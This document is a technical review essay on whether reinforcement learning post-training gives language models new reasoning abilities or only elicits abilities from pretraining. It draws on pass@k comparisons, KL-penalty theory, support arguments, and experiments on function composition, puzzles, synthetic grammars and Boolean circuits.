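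In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learned almost entirely during pre-training" (quoted in Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026, *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*). On this view, alignment, the tuning that turns a text predictor into an assistant, teaches the model which formats to use with users. Zhou and colleagues supported this by fine-tuning a pretrained model on only 1,000 examples, after which it followed instructions well. Other researchers got good results by training a set of weights less than 1% the size of the model, or by writing a careful prompt without changing any weights.

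*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) objected that such results show only that superficial methods work to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. Raghavendra and colleagues, and separately Lambert, pointed to tasks on which models need a lot of post-training before their scores level off. They reasoned that a little tuning should be enough if the models already had the ability.

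Vergara-Browne and colleagues attribute the disagreement to undefined terms and propose a measurement. They define the complexity of a task, at a given score, as the length of the shortest program that reaches that score. Under this definition, the hypothesis is that many complex tasks need only a short program once the program can use a pretrained model's weights. The program's length includes any fine-tuning data, added weights or prompts. They tested models of 3 to 32 billion weights on mathematics, translation and instruction following, and found that programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. Pretrained models typically needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes to reach their best scores, and post-training cut this length by several orders of magnitude.

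The hypothesis survives in this form, but it gives post-training a larger role than the word "superficial" implies. The measure also doesn't count the work of finding the program. Reinforcement learning has to search for it, much as someone who doesn't know a lock's combination may have to try thousands to find the few digits that open it.

### Base models given many attempts

The best-known evidence about reasoning comes from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025). They gave the same questions to models before and after reinforcement learning, usually with 128, 256 or 1,024 attempts per question. They reasoned that if the training had taught a model to solve new problems, the trained model should stay ahead of the original however many attempts both get.

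For mathematics, the researchers used the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights, and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. The trained versions came from an open project that had applied GRPO with a reward for correct answers only. The researchers also included Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, two models with strong AIME scores. The six mathematics benchmarks ranged from grade-school problems (GSM8K) to AIME 2024. Three other benchmarks tested programming, and two combined mathematics with images. For programming and images, the starting models had already been through instruction tuning or distillation, because reinforcement learning on a base model is unstable for these tasks. Each starting model and its trained version got the same prompt, without worked examples, and could write at least 16,384 tokens.

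The trained models were ahead at k = 1, but the base models caught up when k reached the tens or hundreds, then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-weight base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. Oat-Zero and DAPO led by nearly 30 points on AIME 2024 at k = 1 but lost their leads as k increased. The programming and image benchmarks showed the same pattern.

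The starting models solved almost all the problems that the trained models solved. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In one stretch of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 19 of the 20 problems that the trained model solved. On Minerva, training raised the success rate on many questions from 10% or 20% to nearly 100%, but it also increased the number of questions that the model never solved.

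A model can reach a right answer through bad reasoning, so Yue and colleagues read the chains of thought for the hardest GSM8K questions that each model had solved. The base model had at least one sound chain for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. Critics still argue that lucky answers inflate pass@k on mathematics benchmarks.

### Six algorithms and longer training

To check whether their result was due to one weak algorithm, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with six reinforcement learning algorithms on 2,000 competition problems from Omni-MATH. They tested the trained models on 821 held-out problems and on MATH500. They also continued the GRPO run for three times as long.

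| Training | Omni-MATH pass@1 (%) | Omni-MATH pass@256 (%) | MATH500 pass@1 (%) | MATH500 pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| PPO | 26.8 | 69.2 | 75.2 | 97.2 |
| ReMax | 23.8 | 67.5 | 73.5 | 96.6 |
| RLOO | 28.1 | 69.2 | 75.0 | 97.4 |
| Reinforce++ | 28.0 | 69.7 | 75.4 | 96.8 |
| DAPO | 26.5 | 67.0 | 75.6 | 96.4 |
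| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

The choice of algorithm made little difference. On Omni-MATH, the best algorithm's pass@1 was about 41 points below what the base model reached in 256 attempts, so on this view reinforcement learning has drawn out only a fraction of what pretraining taught.

The same numbers weaken the paper's broader claim that base models score higher at large k on every benchmark. At k = 256, all six algorithms outperformed the base model on MATH500, and three scored slightly higher than it on Omni-MATH. The differences are mostly a point or less, which suggests that training left coverage roughly unchanged. Only the longer GRPO run shows a clear loss on Omni-MATH, from 68.3% to 63.9%, while pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%.

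Yue and colleagues tried two remedies. Sampling 32 rollouts per question instead of 8 raised pass@k slightly, but the base model still scored higher. They also suspected that the trained model's answers had become too alike, so they raised its sampling temperature until its token choices were as varied as the base model's. This closed only part of the gap in pass@k.

### Whether the trained model's answers surprise the base model

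Two models can solve the same problems in different ways, so Yue and colleagues also measured how well the base model predicts the trained model's answers. They used perplexity, the exponential of the average next-token loss. A perplexity of 1 means the base model predicted every token with certainty. The base model gave the trained model's answers perplexities in the lower part of the range it gave its own, so they looked like typical base-model output. From this and the overlap in solved problems, Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were all already in the base model's distribution.

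That is a large conclusion to draw from a test that used 16 answers per model on just two AIME problems. Perplexity is also an average, so it can be low even when a few tokens are very unlikely. If the base model gives every token in a 1,000-token answer a probability of 0.9, the perplexity is 1.11. If 40 of those tokens instead have a probability of 0.1, the perplexity rises only to 1.21, but the base model would choose all 40 only about once in $10^{40}$ attempts. It might still reach the right answer through different reasoning, but low perplexity alone doesn't show that it would have found this solution.

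### The contrast with distillation

Distillation gave a different result. Yue and colleagues compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with two versions of it, one trained with reinforcement learning (Oat-Zero) and one fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's answers. The distilled model scored well above the base model at every k they tested. They take this to show that a model can learn new reasoning patterns from a stronger teacher's text but not from its own samples.

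The comparison shows that pass@k can detect an expansion. But like the other results from distilling R1, it can't show whether the new patterns came from pretraining R1's much larger base model or from R1's reinforcement learning.

The paper was a runner-up for best paper at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. In the accompanying talk, Yue and colleagues reported similar results from a preliminary test on Magistral Medium, a larger model that the French company Mistral trained purely with RLVR. They limited their claim to current methods in the open-source community and called the discovery of new strategies through reinforcement learning an open challenge. Their suggestions for meeting it included more varied training problems, better exploration, feedback on intermediate steps, and tools that bring in outside information.

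They attribute the limit to the number of possible answers. The programs that taught themselves Go could start from random play, but a language model that started from random text would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining makes rewards possible by making sensible answers more likely. It also keeps the model close to the answers it already gives, because most attempts at something different produce nonsense and earn no reward.

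### The best answer distribution under a KL penalty

The view also has a mathematical argument behind it. Many versions of reinforcement learning subtract a KL penalty for drifting from a reference model, usually the starting model. Fix one question, and let $\pi_0(y)$ be the reference model's probability for answer $y$, $r(y)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. Training looks for the distribution $\pi$ that maximises

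$$F(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y) \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

Now define a candidate solution

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta \log\big(\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big) + \beta \log Z$. Putting this into $F$ leaves

$$F(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

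The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the unique best distribution. The new probability of an answer is proportional to its old probability times $e^{r/\beta}$.

Suppose the reference model gives correct answers a total probability of 0.1, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\beta = 0.5$. The multiplier for correct answers is $e^2 \approx 7.39$. Then

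$$\frac{0.1 \times 7.39}{0.1 \times 7.39 + 0.9 \times 1} = \frac{0.739}{1.639} \approx 0.45.$$

If the starting probability is 0, the numerator is $0 \times 7.39 = 0$, so the result is 0 for any reward and any positive $\beta$. In this idealised picture, reinforcement learning can only redistribute probability among answers the reference model could already give.

The formula is much less restrictive for answers that are merely rare. It multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, which is about 22,000 when $\beta = 0.1$. A correct answer with a starting probability of one in a million would rise to about 2%, or to 99.8% with $\beta = 0.05$. Developers can also replace the reference copy during training. DeepSeek did this every 400 steps for R1-Zero, so the multipliers could compound over 26 periods.

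Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, derive the same rule and point out a problem it raises for a simple version of the view. The probabilities of all correct answers grow by the same factor, so their proportions stay the same. In the example above, correct answers with probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 rise to 0.36 and 0.09. The total chance of success never falls, so pass@k never falls for any k. The formula therefore can't explain why trained models sometimes fail on problems that the base model could solve. Those failures must come from differences between real training and the ideal.

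### The support argument

Wu and colleagues make the limit explicit with the idea of support, the set of correct answers to which a model gives a probability above zero. Their argument does not need a KL penalty. It runs as follows:

1. Training starts from the base model, which gives each possible answer some probability.
2. Each update uses only answers that the current model has sampled, and a model never samples an answer whose probability is zero.
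3. The reward makes sampled answers more or less probable, but it supplies no answers of its own.
4. An answer at zero before an update therefore stays at zero after it, and the same holds for every later update.

The trained model's support then lies inside the base model's, and no amount of this training can produce a correct answer from outside it.

The main reply is that a transformer has some chance of producing any finite answer, including a correct proof of any provable theorem, because the softmax function that turns its scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero. The fourth step also has a weakness, since it assumes that training can set each answer's probability separately. Answers share the network's weights, so an update on one answer also changes the probabilities of answers that the model has never sampled.

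Wu and colleagues concede that softmax never gives an answer a probability of exactly zero. They replace zero with a small cutoff $\varepsilon$, and call the correct answers above it the model's empirical support. An answer can cross this cutoff in either direction during training, so the theorem no longer settles the dispute, which is now about how rare an answer has to be before training can't find it.

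### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues sampled up to 8,192 answers per question in mathematics and at least 1,024 in other subjects, and recorded which questions each model solved at least once before and after reinforcement learning. They then counted the gained questions, which a model solved only after this training, and the lost questions, which it solved only before it.

| Trained model | Solved by both | Gained | Lost | Solved by neither |
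|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B-v2 | 2,388 | 48 | 175 | 793 |
| Nemotron-1-7B | 2,715 | 28 | 56 | 605 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 2,685 | 26 | 86 | 607 |
| Nemotron-1-14B | 2,418 | 8 | 23 | 501 |
| Phi4-Reason-Plus-14B | 2,474 | 16 | 23 | 437 |
| OLMo-2-1B (256 answers, mathematics only) | 761 | 83 | 104 | 599 |

Every model here lost more questions than it gained. Wu and colleagues stress that few of the questions the trained models solved were new, at most about 2% for the five larger studies. That percentage is low partly because the starting models had already solved most of the questions. ProRL's training gained 48 of the 841 questions its starting model never solved, or 5.7%, and lost 6.8% of those it had solved. For OLMo-2-1B, both rates are about 12%. Some of the gains and losses are also due to chance, because a model that solves a question once in several thousand attempts can succeed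 in one batch of samples and fail in the next.

ProRL began with a 1.5-billion-weight model already distilled from DeepSeek-R1, and several of the others also began with distilled models. OLMo-2-1B had already been through preference tuning. These results therefore measure what reinforcement learning adds to a model that has learned to reason from examples, rather than what it adds to pretraining alone.

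### How rare is too rare

One task in the same study was to colour a graph of 20 points so that no two connected points shared a colour. ProRL solved 88.1% of these problems in one attempt, while its starting model solved almost none. The starting model solved 40.6% with 1,024 attempts and 90.1% with 4,096. ProRL's result would therefore count as a new ability if the cutoff were 16 attempts, but as elicitation if it were 4,096.

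On questions about family relationships, ProRL's starting model did better than ProRL when both were given many attempts. The starting model rose from 14% with one attempt to 100% with 1,024, while ProRL rose only from 84% to 88%.

Even a large number of failed attempts can't show that a model lacks an ability. Wu and colleagues calculate that a model that fails 8,192 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as one in 2,700, at the usual 95% confidence level. Yue and colleagues accept that, given an astronomically large number of attempts, even random tokens would produce a correct answer. Their argument depends on the base model succeeding within a practical number of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

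Training also uses a limited number of samples, but that number can be much larger than in a test. R1-Zero's run included about 5.3 million rollouts. At a success rate of one in a thousand, that many rollouts would yield thousands of successes to learn from, and at one in a million, about five. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) followed 3,795 training questions on which a model had failed in all of its first eight samples. The model solved about 65% of them at least once during training. Repeated sampling would have produced some of those successes without any learning, but the result shows that failing the first eight samples does not reliably predict whether a model will solve a question during training.

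Theoretical work also emphasizes how likely the base model was to answer correctly before reinforcement learning. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a guarantee for training on the model's own answers, but the chance that the guarantee holds is no greater than the base model's average probability of a correct answer. Its experiments suggest that training succeeds on questions where the base model already had a non-trivial probability of answering correctly.

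### How training loses correct answers

The ideal KL solution preserves the relative probabilities of correct answers, but a real training run samples only a few rollouts at a time. If a batch contains the common solution but not the rare one, the update favours the common one and makes the rare one less likely to appear in the next batch. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing loop in which valid alternatives eventually stop appearing, along with the gradient that could restore them.

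*The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports a related effect on questions the base model rarely answers correctly. Training made the base model's most confident answers to these questions more likely, even when they were wrong. A wrong answer earns no reward on its own question, so this increase presumably comes from updates on other questions, which change the same weights.

When a model stops producing certain solutions after reinforcement learning, it may often have lost only the ability to start them, and still be able to finish them. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) studied arithmetic problems with several families of valid solution. After training with PPO, a model completed a solution from a chosen family in 1.8% of free attempts, but in 21.2% of attempts when given only the first piece of that solution. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization*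 (2026) likewise found that RLVR mainly changes the ranking of openings that the base model already had. Both results fit the view that training selects among existing routes, and they suggest that some of the lost coverage is recoverable.

### A few decisive tokens

If reinforcement learning mostly selects among routes, a base model should do nearly as well when something else makes the selection. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested this with Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO. Training had raised pass@1 on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. As they generated each answer, they had both models predict every next token. When the models' most probable tokens differed, they used the trained model's token. Otherwise, they sampled from the base model.

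In the combined system, the base model wrote about 96% of the tokens, yet pass@1 reached 18.4%, which recovered 90.5% of the trained model's gain over the base model. Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35% of the gain by itself. With 256 attempts, the combined system solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model alone. The base model could evidently do most of the reasoning once it was on the right path, and keeping its variety was useful.

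The borrowed tokens still mattered. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same opening and rule but used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models disagreed, pass@1 was only 14.7%. Other researchers have matched reinforcement learning on some benchmarks by sampling differently from the base model, but the version that Zhang and colleagues tried gave no consistent gain on AIME. The trained model supplied few tokens, but they were hard to replace because each one changed everything the base model wrote after it, and the answers became almost twice as long.

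## The view that reinforcement learning builds new abilities

Yue and colleagues compared models by giving them many attempts at each problem. People who think reinforcement learning can create abilities reply that a base model has little left to learn from a benchmark if it already solves nearly every problem within a few hundred attempts. They argue that a fairer test would start with problems the model keeps failing and check whether it solves them after training with a reward.

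Liu, Diao and colleagues made an early attempt in *ProRL* (2025), running reinforcement learning for much longer than usual on a small model that already reasoned step by step. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), this widened the range of problems the model could solve on tasks where it had started out badly, such as two-dimensional puzzles made of letters. Wu and colleagues' tests complicate that claim, since the starting model, when given thousands of attempts, caught up with the ProRL model on some tasks.

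ProRL used a large and mixed training set, which makes it hard to tell what the model learned from the reward and what it had seen before, so later researchers invented new tasks.

### Composing string functions

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, wrote 25 small functions that change a string of letters, for example by removing adjacent repeats. Each function had a meaningless name such as func_16. To teach Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the functions, they first had it answer questions with the function's code in the prompt. They then fine-tuned it on its own correct answers with the code removed from the prompt, so it had to recall what each function did from the name.

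In the second stage, the model had to predict the output of nested calls such as func_2(func_16(x)). It received a reward of 1 for the right string and saw no worked examples. Yuan and colleagues trained it on some of the functions and tested it on the others. They compared this training with reinforcement learning on single functions and with several rounds of RFT on the same pairs.

| Second-stage training | Accuracy on two nested functions (%) | Accuracy on three nested functions (%) |
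|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25 | Near 0 |
| RFT on pairs | 15 | At most 2.6 |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64 | 27 |

Reinforcement learning that included pairs of nested functions also raised accuracy on problems with four from 1% to 15%, although the model had never trained on more than two.

To test the effect of more attempts, they compared the starting model with one trained on a mix of single functions and pairs. On problems with one or two functions, the trained model's lead shrank as the number of attempts grew, as Yue and colleagues would predict. On harder problems the lead widened. With five nested functions, it grew from 4 points at one attempt to about 25 points at 1,024. Every answer could run to 8,192 tokens, so the length limit is unlikely to explain the starting model's failures.

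Reinforcement learning also changed the kinds of errors the model made. Yuan and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify the model's answers to problems with three nested functions. Before reinforcement learning on problems with two functions, more than half of the answers ignored the nesting and over a third misread it. Afterwards, none ignored it, 28.1% were correct, and 55% followed the nesting correctly but made a mistake on an individual function.

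The skill also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A model that had learned the basic Countdown skills solved about 17% of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on the string task, which included pairs but no Countdown puzzles, raised this to 35%. A model with the same string training but without the basic Countdown skills failed completely.

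The comparison with RFT is imperfect because RFT ran at twenty times the learning rate and with a different batch size. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026) raises the more basic objection that a large pretrained model may already have patterns of composition that reinforcement learning merely amplifies. Llama's pretraining data surely included a lot of code, where nested function calls are common.

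The first stage might even have hidden a skill the model already had. It fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 answers about single functions, which could easily have taught it to look for only one function. Reinforcement learning would then have restored an old ability rather than built a new one. The transfer to Countdown fits either explanation. Testing the original Llama on nested calls, with the code in the prompt, would help show which is right.

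### Whether a model must first see composed examples

Other experiments also indicate that training on separate skills is not enough to teach models to combine them. *OMEGA* (2025) applied reinforcement learning to individual mathematical skills. The models often scored above 69% on each skill alone, but in almost all cases they failed when a problem needed two together. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to the training set, which gave the models no incentive to combine skills, and their own training run on single functions had the same result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks improved the separate skills, but training on the separate skills carried over less well to combinations.

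Training on combined problems seems to help models solve longer combinations. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems in pairs so that solving one required the answer to the other. After reinforcement learning on these pairs, a 4-billion-weight model solved 69.4% of chains of three problems, compared with 40.3% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A 30-billion-weight model's score rose from 58.5% to 78.4%. These scores are averages over eight attempts, so they don't show whether the base models could have solved the chains with more attempts.

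Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied the arithmetic puzzle Countdown by representing each solution as a tree of arithmetic steps. After reinforcement learning, models solved puzzles with more numbers than they had trained on and used tree shapes absent from training. They learned shallow, balanced trees first and still had difficulty with some deep, lopsided ones.

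The strongest evidence against Yuan and colleagues' interpretation comes from Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman's *Select and Improve* (2026). They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct arithmetic modulo 11, in which numbers wrap round to 0 after 10, and replaced the numbers with arbitrary symbols so that memorised sums wouldn't help. Some problems gave a starting number and a list of operations to carry out. In others, the model had to work out the starting number from the result.

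They then applied reinforcement learning to chains of three to five such problems, each using the answer to an earlier one. Accuracy rose substantially if the SFT examples had included chains of two, but did not improve if they had included only separate problems, although the model could solve the separate parts.

The tasks each group started with may explain part of the disagreement. Yuan and colleagues began with pairs, on which their model must have succeeded occasionally. Krishnamurthy and colleagues began with chains of at least three, and GRPO has nothing to reinforce if the model never completes one. The theory in Kong, Liu and colleagues' *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) also requires some initial success. They prove that training on rewarded answers makes a reasoning step more common if the model already takes it in some but not all of its attempts, and succeeds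 more often when it does. On their account, SFT supplies whole solutions in which the steps are tangled together, and reinforcement learning separates the reusable parts.

Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, give reinforcement learning a smaller role. In their program-writing experiments with Qwen3 and Llama models, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) determined how many operations a model could combine, and reinforcement learning preserved that number but did not increase it. They also found that a handful of SFT examples was enough if no shortcut could solve them, while ten times as many examples with shortcuts had no effect.

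Krishnamurthy and colleagues saw reinforcement learning extend a method the model already knew. One of their models had learned only to work backwards from the result, on problems with two to five operations. Before reinforcement learning, it solved 38.9% of problems with six to nine operations that asked for the starting number. Reinforcement learning on problems of that length raised this to 96.0%, while reinforcement learning on the shorter problems lowered it to 25.6%. They never saw the model come up with a method that was missing from its supervised fine-tuning examples.

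### Hundreds of flat steps, then a sudden jump

Sun and colleagues wanted a task that no pretraining data could contain. They started from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The researchers invented a text language for describing the factories and wrote new puzzles. In the HAS family of puzzles, the factory must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the HAS puzzles when given 128 attempts at each.

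Ordinary GRPO made no progress, as expected when every reward is zero. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit for the share of test cases that a factory handled correctly. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, but almost no factories passed every test. They then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of the model's attempts succeeded. Then the success rate rose sharply, and the trained model solved the whole family. They call the jump grokking, a term for sudden generalisation after a long time without visible progress.

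Each step used 16 rollouts for each of 48 puzzles, so the flat stretch amounted to about 346,000 attempts. A success rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 35 successes, and GRPO would have strongly reinforced each one. Useful learning can therefore occur while the curve looks flat. For the same reason, 128 failures per puzzle can't show that the original model had no chance of success.

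Partial credit gave the model more information than a pass or fail would, but it contained no solutions, so the model still had to find the working design itself. Practice on related puzzles could replace partial credit. Models that first trained on another puzzle family, about matching patterns, went on to master HAS, but models that first trained on an equally hard family about comparing numbers did not. Partial credit didn't help on a harder family, called PREPEND, and the model never produced a complete solution.

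It is debatable how new the successful method was. A factory that detects a sequence works much like a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads symbols one at a time. Textbooks explain how to build one for any sequence. Sun and colleagues acknowledge the resemblance but argue that the game's few parts require a different kind of reasoning. The model may have only learned to express a familiar idea in an unfamiliar language, but it could not do even that in 128 attempts before training.

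In a second task, the same model wrote programs to simulate balls bouncing inside moving shapes. Sun and colleagues trained it on six skills separately, such as handling a rotating box or adding gravity. On several combinations it had not been trained on, its success rate rose from near zero to between 60% and 70%. This is much better than the result in *OMEGA*. Sun and colleagues suggest that code is easier to combine because a program can join two working modules. The success rate stayed near zero on problems that needed a new idea, such as recognising a perfectly periodic path.

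### A curriculum with a little help from a teacher

Showing a model a few solutions can also get it past the point where every attempt fails. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with five models of 7 or 8 billion weights. Cai and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers to each training problem to find the problems that a model rarely or never solved. A teacher model wrote solutions to between 20 and 43 of these problems, and they fine-tuned the model on those solutions before applying GRPO to a wider set of problems. They repeated the cycle three times.

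They tested the models on MATH500 and two years of AIME. Averaged over models and benchmarks, training with the curriculum raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while GRPO without the curriculum lowered it by 0.5. The starting models had left 538 problems unsolved after 256 attempts, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. The curriculum models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 problems that their starting models had solved.

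This is good evidence that the full procedure expands what a model can solve within 256 attempts, but it doesn't show that the reward was responsible. The teacher's solutions came from outside the model, and distillation can raise large-k scores by itself. Separating the effects of distillation and reinforcement learning would require a version with the same fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning.

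Some of the starting scores also look too low. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B had already learned to reason from a version of DeepSeek-R1, yet it scored 15.2% on MATH500 with one attempt, compared with 49.8% for the older Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Such models write long answers, so a short length limit or a grading problem could have hidden much of what it could do. Training that shortened or tidied its answers would then look like a new ability.

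Ordinary GRPO's results also varied widely around their average. GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did, but lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's pass@256 on MATH500 from 73.6% to 55.4%.

### A grammar with known pretraining data

Abdulsalam and colleagues avoided the uncertainty about pretraining by doing the pretraining themselves. They invented a grammar of 20 letters in which each letter can expand into one, two or three different strings. For example, *a* can become *qs*, *q* can become *nd*, and *s* can become *iq*. Each rule also works in reverse, so *nd* contracts to *q*. No two rules produce the same string.

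They trained a 12-layer transformer from random weights on chains of these rewrites. Each line of a chain applied exactly one rule to a word, and the next line started from the result. A program generated the chains by choosing rules at random, with no goal.

For the next stage, they took a target letter, expanded it several times, and gave the model only the final word and the target. From *ndiq*, with target *a*, the model could write:

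1. *ndiq* becomes *qiq*, because *nd* contracts to *q*.
2. *qiq* becomes *qs*, because *iq* contracts to *s*.
3. *qs* becomes *a*.

The reward was 1 if the lines had the right format, each began with the word that ended the previous one, and the last word was the target. Otherwise it was 0. The reward program did not check whether each rewrite obeyed the grammar, though the researchers could check this afterwards.

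Answers were limited to 256 tokens. A solution with one contraction per line fits within that limit only on the easiest of five levels, so on the others the model has to do more in each line. The pretrained model solved 17.5% of the problems overall at pass@1024, and none on the two hardest levels. After GRPO, the model solved problems on those two levels within 16 attempts.

The researchers could follow how this happened in the model's written steps. The model first became more reliable at single contractions, then began to combine them. Some of its new steps carried out two independent contractions at once, such as going from *ndiq* straight to *qs*. Others skipped the intermediate result of a sequence, such as going from *qiq* straight to *a*. Over time the model settled on a set of valid combined steps that it kept reusing. Abdulsalam and colleagues compare this to chunking in human learning,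 by which chess experts learn to see familiar groups of pieces as single units.

### Why RFT copied useless steps

Abdulsalam and colleagues also trained the pretrained model with RFT, using the same prompts, the same number of rollouts and the same penalty for drifting from the pretrained model. Performance improved quickly at first and then plateaued. The model explored plenty of new steps, but many were invalid shortcuts.

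Their explanation comes from the GRPO advantage. If $n$ of the $G$ rollouts for a prompt are correct, each correct one has an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-n)/n}$ and each wrong one has $-\sqrt{n/(G-n)}$. Now take some kind of step that appears in a share $u$ of the correct rollouts and a share $v$ of the wrong ones. The correct rollouts that contain it number $un$, and their advantages add up to $u\sqrt{n(G-n)}$. The wrong ones that contain it number $v(G-n)$, and theirs add up to $-v\sqrt{n(G-n)}$. Together they give the step a total of

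$$\sqrt{n(G-n)}\,(u - v).$$

The square root is positive, so the sign depends only on which share is larger. GRPO favours a step if it is more common among the successes than among the failures for the same prompt.

If 2 of 8 rollouts are correct, the square root is about 3.46. A useful step that appears in both correct rollouts and in 1 of the 6 wrong ones gets $3.46 \times (1 - 1/6) \approx +2.89$. A useless step that appears in 1 correct rollout and in 5 wrong ones gets $3.46 \times (1/2 - 5/6) \approx -1.15$, so GRPO makes it rarer. RFT trains only on the two correct rollouts, so it reinforces the useless step along with everything else in the answer that contained it.

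This is consistent with the earlier result that RFT and the policy gradient push in the same direction on average. With unlimited samples, a step that makes no difference to success would be as common among the correct answers as among all answers, so imitating the correct ones would leave its frequency unchanged. But here each prompt had only four rollouts, so a useless step that got into a successful answer by luck became a training example, and RFT used no failed answers to offset it.

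However, the reward formula does not depend on whether each step is valid. An answer that went from *ndiq* to *qq* and then to *a* would have received the full reward, although no series of contractions leads from *ndiq* to *qq* or from *qq* to *a*. GRPO would have reinforced such steps if they had been more common among the successes. Something else must have steered the model towards valid steps, probably pretraining on real rules.

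### Chains of contractions in pretraining

To find out what the pretraining had to contain, Abdulsalam and colleagues varied how often the random chains shortened a word. They multiplied the weight of every available contraction by a number $\rho$, which was 4 in the main experiment. If a word allows three expansions and one contraction that start with equal weights, the chance of a contraction is $1/4$ when $\rho = 1$ and $4/7$ when $\rho = 4$.

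Reinforcement learning never reliably led to combined steps when $\rho$ was low, but they appeared earlier and more often when $\rho$ was higher. A high $\rho$ makes contractions both more common overall and more likely to follow one another. To separate these effects, the researchers built another dataset with about as many contractions as the $\rho = 2$ data but fewer in a row. A model pretrained on it behaved much like the one with $\rho = 1$.

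So besides knowing the individual rules, the model needed to have seen stretches in which one contraction followed another, which reinforcement learning could then compress. Abdulsalam and colleagues readily accept that this falls well short of creating an ability from nothing. In their account, pretraining supplies the ingredients and reinforcement learning assembles them into a procedure that the base model almost never produced.

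### Boolean circuits in Qwen3-4B

In the grammar, a combined step always involves the same letters, so the model could have memorised a list of useful rewrites. To test for this, Abdulsalam and colleagues gave Qwen3-4B circuits to simplify. A circuit is a list of logic gates, each of which takes inputs of 0 or 1 and outputs 0 or 1. An exclusive-or gate, written $\oplus$, outputs 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1. If $g_1 = B \oplus B$ and $g_2 = A \oplus g_1$, one step simplifies $g_1$ to 0 and another simplifies $g_2$ to $A$. A combined step goes directly from $A \oplus (B \oplus B)$ to $A$.

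The researchers replaced the gate names with arbitrary tokens, then used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) to teach the model what the tokens meant and how to remove one gate at a time. The SFT examples included none of the combined steps that the researchers later examined. They then trained the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, rewarding the final answer and limiting output to 128 tokens. Before GRPO, the model solved 39 of 40 circuits whose step-by-step solution fitted the limit. When circuits had one, two, three or four gates too many for that solution to fit, it rarely succeeded even in 1,024 attempts. After GRPO, it solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 such circuits, respectively, within 16 attempts. All of these solutions used a valid combined step, and an exact check of the algebra found no errors.

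The variable names changed from problem to problem, so memorised strings would not have helped. The researchers counted how often the trained model correctly applied four kinds of combined step where they were possible. In the table, $\wedge$ means "and", $\vee$ means "or" and $\neg$ means "not".

| Simplification | Needed during reinforcement learning | Correct uses |
|---|---|---|
| $X \oplus (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | Yes | 20 of 20 |
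| $X \wedge (Y \oplus \neg Y) \to X$ | Yes | 22 of 22 |
| $X \vee (Y \oplus Y) \to X$ | No | 7 of 9 |
| $(X \wedge Y) \vee X \to X$ | No | 0 of 11 |

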